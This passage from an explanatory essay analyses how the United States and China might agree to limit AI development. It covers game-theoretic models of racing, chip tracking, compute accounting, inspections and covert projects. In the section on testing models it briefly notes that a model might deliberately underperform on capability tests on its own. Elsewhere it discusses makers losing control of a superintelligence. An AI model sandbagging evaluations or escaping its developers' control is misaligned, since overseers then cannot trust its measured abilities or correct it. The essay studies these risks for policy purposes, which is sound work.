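A simpler rule would let AI systems suggest changes to training code and new training runs, but require a person to review and start each one. Inspectors could check who approved a run, and large runs are few enough for people to review properly. Reviewing the code would be harder, because agents write so much of it that careful human review would slow the companies down considerably, though that is part of the purpose. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for this kind of research is a much milder measure, and the company can drop it at any time.

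The leading country would still give up a great deal under the rule. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, and automated research may soon be their main way of doing so. China would also lose automated research, which it might otherwise use to catch up.

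## Why would rival states join an agreement and stay in it?

Every limit on AI described so far would require both the United States and China to give something up. A government will sign an agreement only if it expects to do better under it than in a race, and will keep complying only if it doesn't expect to do even better by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish these two conditions.

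### The payoff from racing alone

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, the state that restrains gets 0, and the racing state's payoff is not yet specified. These numbers are invented. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
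| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 or 4 |
| A races | 2 or 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If racing alone is worth 2, each state wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this a trust dilemma. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is the better choice when p is above 50 per cent.

If racing alone yields 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then yields 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always 1 more than restraint. Even a state that fully trusts its rival does better by racing, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 that mutual restraint would have yielded.

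Inspections can change this. Suppose the rival shows restraint but resumes racing if it catches the other state cheating, which leaves the cheat with 1. If q is the chance of detection, cheating yields an average of q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q. Restraint is then at least as good when q is 1/3 or more. If racing alone yields 10 instead of 4, q has to be at least 7/9. Inspectors who miss most violations could therefore protect an agreement when cheating brings a modest gain, but not when it brings something close to world dominance.

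The terms of an agreement affect how much a state gains by defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that an agreement is most stable when defecting first does the least to improve a state's chance of winning the race. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a state that ends it then has more to lose.

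### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They borrow two assumptions from advocates of an American crash programme: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

On those assumptions, winning looks much less attractive. China would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if its makers lost control. They would be especially likely to lose control if its abilities grew very fast, but if its abilities grew more slowly, rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Even if its makers kept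 control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states restrain themselves, 1 each if both race, and 2 for racing alone while the other state gets 0. With these payoffs, restraint is at least as good a choice as racing if the probability p that the rival restrains itself is at least one-ninth (10p ≥ p + 1). This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

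Another of their examples shows how a state that cares only about survival might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. The argument for a trust dilemma therefore depends on how officials compare losing control with losing to a rival, and they may disagree with Katzke and Futerman about both risks.

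### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

President Trump's public statements suggest that he thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a game with even less room for a deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a very large payoff from racing while others hold back. Since he sees little wrong with AI, he may see little benefit in mutual restraint. If a government expects more from an open race than from an agreement, it won't sign even if inspections are perfect.

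American policy has not consistently matched the slogans. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, including those on Nvidia's H200. The government would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up if it believed that coming second would be fatal.

China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of such a race come almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Beijing may see a contest over industry and useful products, in which second place is tolerable. But the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,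 2026). That is a company's plan and not state policy, but American officials may not make the distinction.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that US and Chinese interests would not always coincide, but that the two countries' dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington seems to see a mixed game, in which both sides gain from trust on avoiding accidents but not on who leads in AI.

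Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe, since a president who wanted a deal might still say he was ready to race. But such statements can do harm even if they are bluffs. In the hypothetical trust dilemma, if China's estimate of the chance of American restraint fell from 60 to 40 per cent, racing would become its better choice, even though the payoffs had not changed.

### How races become dangerous

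Rivals choose how carefully to race as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

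Suppose that dropping all precautions would exactly offset the largest possible gap in skill, and that no team knows any team's skill, including its own. With an enmity of 1, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five.

The risk in this race rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two bitter rivals know each other's skill exactly, because a team that knows it is only just ahead cuts corners to stay there. This seems to be an argument against inspections, which would show each government how close its rival is.

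But Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its level of safety once, with no chance to respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for responses and find that secrecy is harmful. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, either can happen, and the outcome depends on the companies' expectations, as in a trust dilemma.

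Companies keep to this pacing without a treaty because each slows down to protect its own profits. The pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest models, since a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A working agreement would give both governments ways to respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to how they would act under a treaty. Before a treaty exists, news that a rival is close could still speed up the race.

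### Gan's clock

A government that catches another state cheating also needs time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how that time changes during a pause.

Gan starts with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it helps the follower less as the gap narrows.

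Suppose, to use simpler numbers than Gan's, that the leader stops when the follower is 100 points behind. Each month, the follower gains 2.5 points from its own research, and diffusion closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap. At first it gains 12.5 points a month, which would close the gap in 8 months if it continued. But it gains only 7.5 points a month when the gap is 50 points, and 3.5 when the gap is 10, so catching up takes about 16 months. In Gan's own example, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, and the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that is six months ahead. A leader can therefore pause alone for longer than its lead suggests, but not indefinitely.

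Now suppose both countries agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months but continue their safety research. The gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has much more compute, so it catches up sooner and the leader has less time to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

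The agreement in his example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from a race. Deterring cheating takes about a 32 per cent chance of detection (0.7 / 2.2), by the same reasoning as in the invented game. Inspectors need to monitor more intensively to reach 32 per cent in six months than in 12, and each country has to pay for that monitoring. An agreement can hold only while neither country pays more for adequate monitoring than it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which is 1.5 in this example.

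| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches the limit at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Without that commitment, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The example stops there because the planned pause would then end before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a government needs two months to restart its programme,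 cooperation can last only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

Gan presents these dates as illustrations, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself, and says there is no evidence to guide the value he gives to survival or control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the 81 per cent follows from them. He assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may last only until month 12.4.

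He also treats being overtaken as a decisive defeat, which is more doubtful. In his example, a leader that did nothing for the whole 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, because a follower that takes the lead no longer has anyone to learn from. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little from its breakout.

A detection rate of 32 per cent also means that a government that cheated would go undetected about two times in three. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter a rival that calculates as Gan assumes. A government would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a reckless rival. In his example, that much monitoring costs more than three times what either country would pay. His costs don't include the security risk of letting inspectors in. Katzke and Futerman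 cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who think this risk is the main reason arms control is so rare.

In Gan's model, the response time shrinks whatever the payoffs, as long as the countries keep adding compute, so this result depends on far fewer assumptions than the dates do. If compute stopped growing, the follower would need 12 months to catch up throughout the pause. This supports Davidson's advice to limit new data centres early, and it is a problem for Plan A, which pauses for about five years after a huge build-up of chips.

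### Belief in the danger

Leaders act on the danger they perceive, which may be very different from the real one. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both governments think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing the race, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, they face a trust dilemma, and if they fear it less still, both race. In another case, the leading state is worried enough to pause but the trailing state takes the opportunity to race, so one government's fear may not be enough to prevent racing.

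Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium look limited today but are improving because concern about AI is rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters and polls, which reveal little about what Trump or Xi believes. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and one author, Aguirre, has an institute that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Some developers are worried too. VOA reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence.

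More fear doesn't always make an agreement easier to keep. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much grimmer estimates, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. Cooperation becomes possible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation ends in month 10.4. When the risk of catastrophe from a race is 28 per cent, the threat is credible, but cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

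Whether a government joins an agreement and stays in it depends most on whether it thinks it could develop advanced AI alone and survive. If it does, it will see a rival's fear as an opportunity to pull ahead. A government that expects to lose control of the AI even without competitors has no reason to cheat. Bessent expects the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models. Those methods would be most useful if they could show how hard advanced AI is for anyone to control, including the winner of a race.

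### The size of the lead

A large lead makes restraint safer for the leader. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when competitors know one another's skill, the winner's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 20 to 80 per cent. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are almost level.

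Gan's results are consistent with this. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at his standard cost no agreement could start.

A deal is difficult because the follower has to agree to stay behind. In Gan's standard example, each country gets half of the strategic control at stake, whether they race or cooperate. If the leader gets 55 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 per cent it falls to month 2.9. A deal is therefore likely to last longest if the leader keeps its technical lead but gives the follower a generous share of everything else. American policy seeks to keep the lead but does not offer China such a share.

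### Sharing the benefits

Benefit sharing can help by making the agreement worth more to its members or by making it less terrible to lose the race.

In the invented prisoner's dilemma, suppose sharing raises both states' payoffs from mutual restraint from 3 to 3.5. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating then falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If B instead pays A 0.5, a 1/6 chance is also enough to deter A, but B is left with 2.5 and it takes a 1/2 chance to deter B. Joint gains, such as those from medical research that neither state could do as well alone, are better than payments, but a payment is useful when one side is much more tempted to cheat than the other.

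A state needs less trust in its rival when defeat would be less terrible. In the trust dilemma, if a state that restrains alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, restraint becomes the better choice once the rival is at least one-third likely to restrain, down from one-half. But a country with a superintelligence could break its promise to share, and nobody could force it to comply. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries and merging projects, which gives the other side something before the race is over.

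What states share also matters. If the leader shares chips or training methods, the follower can catch up faster, which shortens the period Gan describes. Medicines, income and supervised access to existing models are safer to share. Plan A secures China's consent partly by helping it catch up in both methods and compute, which gives up some of the time America would need to respond to cheating.

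### Coalitions of middle powers

A deal between Washington and Beijing leaves out every other country that might build advanced AI. MIRI's researchers thought that if only those two paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence, spread across 37 countries. Few of them could have afforded a frontier model, but that will change if training becomes cheaper. If each of 20 states had an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a limit, the chance that at least one would break it is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20), compared with about 10 per cent for two states.

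Middle powers such as Canada, Germany and South Korea give up less by joining than the United States or China would, because they have little hope of winning a race. They also have a reason to stay out, since a halt would protect them whether they joined or not. Members could encourage them to join by reserving some benefits for one another, such as access to the best existing models. Countries could also pool their research, which would reduce the number of competing teams. In most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams reduces the danger.

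A coalition could also improve the superpowers' bargain. If other governments paid half the cost of monitoring, Washington and Beijing would face the halved cost in Gan's example, and their agreement could last until month 31.8. Some middle powers are also home to essential chip industry suppliers, including the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. By limiting sales to both superpowers, they could slow the growth of compute and give each side more time to respond to cheating. Most of them depend on the United States for their defence, though, so they are unlikely to do this without American consent.

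Other states could more easily sign a treaty now if it took effect only once the United States and China had both joined. Until then, they would give up almost nothing by signing. Their signatures would also give the two superpowers some assurance that, if they stopped developing AI, the other signatories wouldn't overtake them.

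## How could cheating be detected?

In Gan's example, inspectors need about a one in three chance of catching a cheat. Their chances depend on what they look for. Anyone can copy a new algorithm onto a memory stick, but chips are harder to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives three reasons for building inspections around chips: large AI projects need so much hardware that it is noticeable, states can control who gets it, and inspectors can measure how much computing it does.

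Inspectors would have to find the chips, check what the declared ones are doing, look for hidden ones, and make sure that banned research has stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), assumes that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on secret AI and perhaps billions more on fooling inspectors.

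### Finding the chips

The simplest method needs no new technology. Each government lists its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors visit, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, and install cameras and guarded exits to stop anyone removing chips between visits. The inspectors see the hardware but not the software, so companies reveal few secrets. A government reveals more if the chips share a building with its classified computers, which is why Scher and Thiergart want AI data centres built away from sensitive military sites. They thought such inspections could begin in less than a year if governments had the political will.

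New chips are relatively easy to track because fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced ones when Scher and Thiergart wrote. The millions already in use are harder to find because nobody has kept a central register. *Introducing Plan A* explains how the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5 per cent of them. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC should show where the rest are.

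Smuggling is a reason to doubt that the records are good enough. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, so outside researchers can't say even roughly how many chips are missing. A cooperative Chinese government could probably find many of them, but one that planned to cheat would leave them off its list.

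Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner reveals only a rough position. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If a state extracts that key, another computer can answer from the declared site while the chip works elsewhere. H100s have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that they would withstand a determined state, and thought secure replacements were at least two years away.

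### What the declared chips are doing

Training a model and answering customers' questions use the same basic arithmetic, so it is hard to tell from outside which one a busy chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the computing time spent on all the uses they can confirm, then check that too little is left over for a banned training run.

Inspectors would have little margin for error. In practice an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a data centre with 10,000 of them does about 10^25 a month. MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of that. Inspectors would therefore have to account for at least 90 per cent of the month's work. To rule out a run spread over a year, they would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the year's work. Innocent discrepancies can exceed this margin. Chips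 often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that a company declares as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25, a difference of five times the limit.

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a chip that answers questions only needs to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code. Companies would be unable to use the chips for some legitimate purposes, such as work with video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat the limit.

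It also suits a higher threshold than the one MIRI later chose. A single pod of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations on its own in about seven months. Inspectors would need smaller pods, or a way to interrupt such a run. One idea is to wipe the chips' memory regularly, which would destroy a partly trained model, but that technology is immature. When the engineering firm Amodo first tried to provably wipe a rack of chips, the process took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

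The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services.

Power meters reveal the least about a company's work, but a company that cheats could disguise its training as other work by running it 20 per cent slower. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors read the code once, while the chips do permitted work, and record the power the chips draw. Inspectors would ask to see the code again only if the readings changed.

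Re-running the work gives much stronger evidence. The company keeps a full record of its training, including the data and saved copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors pick segments at random, repeat them on other computers and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, checking 60 would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). A cheat could also try to disguise the purpose of its code and data so that they pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

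The record that makes re-running possible contains a company's most valuable secrets. Both sides would have to trust the building where the re-running took place, and Scher and Thiergart thought setting one up might take years of joint work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to reduce the problem. Network taps record what passes between the chips, but the inspectors receive only a hash of each record, which is a short code that changes if the record is altered but can't be used to reconstruct it. The company keeps the records. When inspectors ask for a random sample, it has to enter the originals into a secure computer, which reports only whether the work was permitted.

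In the system described by MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, several computers of different designs repeat the work and check one another, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. The taps that record traffic provide no evidence about data centres that don't have them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which sets out one method of recording the traffic, does not cover undeclared chips.

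Chips already have some useful features. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that a chip can prove that it is a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates, and that a feature called confidential computing can prove which program is running in a sealed-off part of the chip. But Nvidia didn't design that feature to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a state that owns the chips can take them apart. Chinese inspectors might also suspect that an American chip has a back door.

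A compromise is to put a simpler security processor next to the AI chip and seal both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Governments could add these boxes to existing chips, and a simple processor is easier for both sides to examine for back doors.

In the table, the times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024 of how long development would take.

| Method | What inspectors see | Readiness |
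|---|---|---|
| Slow connections between pods | Cables and network equipment | Less than 1 year |
| Power readings | Code, briefly; then only power use | Less than 2 years |
| Re-running samples of work | Code, data and models, unless a secure site hides them | 1–5 years |
| Network taps with hashes | Hashes and a yes-or-no result | Pilot stage in 2026 |
| Security processor in a sealed box | Whatever the agreement allows it to report | 2–5 years |

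Progress since then has been modest. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but expect that cheats could evade the technical layers until researchers have built and attacked real versions.

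Money is probably not the obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report the AI Futures Project's estimate that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The project thinks the equipment could be ready in one or two years. If governments needed an agreement sooner, they could make up for the missing technology by giving inspectors more access, for example by letting them read the code. That would work today, but each government would have to show its rival some of its most closely guarded information.

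### Testing the right model

An agreement might limit what AI can do as well as how much compute goes into training it. Each government would then want proof that the other had tested the model it actually uses, not a weaker one.

Confidential computing can help inspectors test a model and check that customers get the same one. The test runs in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the model and the inspectors don't have to reveal their questions. The chip also produces a signed hash of the model. If the chips that serve customers produce the same hash, they are running the same model. The hashes may not match if a company has made innocent changes between testing and release, as companies often do, so developers would also need a tamper-proof log of every change.

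Scher and Thiergart considered this problem nearly solved in principle and thought a solution was one to four years from practical use. In 2024 the feature worked on only one Nvidia chip at a time, but the largest models need many. Until a solution is ready, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff and watch the tests, though this would put secrets at greater risk.

A matching hash proves that the inspectors have the right model, but not that the test measured its abilities. The developer could train the model to do badly on the test, or the model could do so on its own. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems. A state could also submit one model and keep a better one secret. Intelligence services might notice the secret model if it transformed an industry or an army. They would find it much harder to detect if the state used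 it only for hacking or AI research, the two uses that would worry a rival most.

### A hidden cluster

Suppose a government keeps 1,000 H100s off its list. Together they do 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second, so they could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about a month. Sixteen chips, the limit for an unmonitored site in MIRI's draft, would need about five years.

Better algorithms shorten both times. The table uses the same rate as MIRI's draft, with the compute needed falling by two-thirds each year. Every row describes a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 operations to train today.

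| Years from now | Operations needed | Time for 1,000 chips | Time for 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 29 days | 5 years | 960 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 20 months | 320 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 7 months | 110 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1 day | 2 months | 36 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 hours | 3 weeks | 12 |

By the fourth year, a cluster that is legal to keep without monitoring could train a banned model in under a month. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits and would eventually be inspecting small businesses and university departments.

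A model of this size would be behind today's frontier. A training run of 10^27 operations would take the 1,000 hidden chips about 79 years, and even 100,000 chips would need nine or ten months. A state that wanted to get ahead by training a new model would therefore have to hide far more chips or wait for much better algorithms.

A state might still be able to hide a large training run by spreading it across many sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state splits 100,000 chips among 20 sites. If this made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a government could easily afford it. Each site of 5,000 H100s would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The world already had around 500 data centres that could draw more than 10 megawatts, and satellite pictures are unlikely to show which of them contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory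 rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Tracking works best for future chips and does much less about those already smuggled.

### Progress that needs few chips

The most serious objection to counting chips is that AI also improves through ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 operations, which eight H100s could perform in four days. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep twice that many chips and would begin monitoring training at ten times that much compute.

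But an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Scher notes that developers often find this, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. Researchers who want to know whether an idea will help a frontier model therefore need a larger cluster, which is easier to detect. One defender of Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

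If that were right, and inspectors could stop all of it, progress would continue at about a tenth of its present pace. It would then take about 37 years, instead of less than four, before sixteen chips could train the banned model in a month. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, which leads to a similar result.

Both figures are informal, and averages don't reflect the danger of a single discovery. A method as important as the transformer would immediately cut the time 16 chips would need from five years to about nine months. A ban on research is therefore useful mainly for gaining time, and governments shouldn't count on a particular number of years.

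### Watching the researchers

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research, grouped by whom inspectors are watching, because a secret state project, a well-known company and a lone academic would cheat in different ways.

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are the easiest to watch. They would have to register their research plans in advance and accept full-time auditors. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could read all their code and report to the inspectors only whether it contained a banned method. Someone would still have to check that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. Inspectors could also test each company's models over time. If a model improved although its maker had declared no new training or research, the inspectors would have reason to investigate.

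A secret project may need the large data centres that inspectors already monitor. Its researchers could discover a new training method on a few hidden chips, but they would want many more to train a powerful model with it. Inspectors who review the code for large training runs could then notice the unpublished method. This check would fail if the project had enough hidden chips to train the model too.

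Governments would depend mostly on spies and informers to find a project that uses no declared chips. Scher suggests rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would pay no penalties, so the treaty's members would need another way to fund the rewards. They would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

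According to Baker and colleagues, the success of such a programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose 200 people work on a covert project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 per cent. The chance drops to 18 per cent if either each person is ten times less likely to report it or the project has only 20 staff.

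Automating AI research would make such small projects possible. Today the people who can advance frontier AI are few enough for governments to watch and interview. Lie detectors would add little to the interviews, because scientists haven't established that they are reliable for this sort of screening. Once AI systems can do the research, a covert project will need hardly anyone except guards and technicians, and no expert will have to disappear from a university to join it. The hidden chips would run the AI researchers and test their ideas. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a ban, which is a good reason to agree on a ban before AI research is automated.

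Like Krier, Scher worries that governments could use monitoring for repression. The risk is low for whistleblower programmes but high for software that records everything a researcher types. Governments could start with whistleblower programmes and limit the software to the few laboratories with the most capable models.

### The odds of a covert project

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate the chance that cheating would succeed under Plan A. A covert project would have to stay hidden and also progress fast enough to win. The group puts the chance of both at "less than 10%" in its scenario, according to a passage a reader quotes beneath one of its posts. It concludes that China would have no good reason to try.

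A discussion below a follow-up to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes an estimate of how many chips China could hide. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments do their jobs competently. With 80 per cent confidence, it puts the AI compute that China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence at between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's total. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some later.

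They then estimate how much a shortage of chips slows research. Their best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. In the part of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million, and roughly half of those are used for AI research, about 200 times as many as the covert project has. Extending the estimate to that gap makes the covert project's intelligence explosion about 60 times slower (6^2.3), with a range of 18 to 120. The estimate may not hold over such a large gap, but even the low end would turn a one-year explosion into an 18-year one.

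The weakest part of this argument concerns algorithms, since a covert project could use any method that companies publish under Plan A. Plan A relies on steering companies towards improvements that need many chips. One reader asked what would stop the project from developing the methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. He also pointed out that, by one estimate, 1.5 million H100s have as much computing power as more than a million human brains. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the shortage of chips would hardly matter. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, and inspectors can't find out by counting chips.

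Stealing advanced models could also give the project a head start. The scenario assumes that the two governments soon become confident that they can prevent this. The authors say that training would stay paused if the governments couldn't, but that the plan needs them to succeed eventually.

Another reader objected that China might not need to win with its covert project, because it would gain from the deal slowing America down and could cheat as well. A slower America is a reason for China to sign, but not to cheat, since China would get that benefit by complying too and would put it at risk if inspectors caught it cheating. A better reason to cheat is insurance, since a government that expects the deal to collapse, or suspects its rival of cheating, might want a hidden cluster even if it had little chance of winning with it. The estimate of less than 10 per cent is therefore not an estimate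 of how likely cheating is.

The team members say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Their estimate also depends on Plan A's huge build-up of legal computing power, which Davidson thinks is dangerous. Half a million hidden chips are a small threat when the other side has 200 million. If a halt stopped chip production or dismantled the industry, the same hidden chips would be a much larger share of the world's compute, and their owner would have more time to use them. Supporters of a halt like MIRI's would need their own estimate, and it would probably be higher.

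## What follows if a state cheats or stays out?

A government tempted to cheat will weigh how likely its rivals are to catch it and how likely they are to then act in time to stop it. In the invented prisoner's dilemma, a one in three chance of detection was enough to deter cheating because the other state always responded. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the rival has to respond effectively to at least two thirds of those caught (1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3). If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the combined chance of detection and effective response has to reach 7/9, so catching half of all cheats wouldn't be enough even if the rival always responded effectively.

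A threat is credible if the government that made it would still want to carry it out after the breach. Threats of sanctions are more credible than threats of air strikes, but sanctions can take years to work, and a cheating state with enough compute might need only months to succeed. Delay matters more the longer a pause lasts, because in Gan's model the time left to respond shrinks as chips accumulate.

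### The ladder in MIRI's draft

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, a party that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer it within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agreement's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused then has 24 hours to open the site. The short deadlines are meant to encourage parties to wait for a ruling before they act alone.

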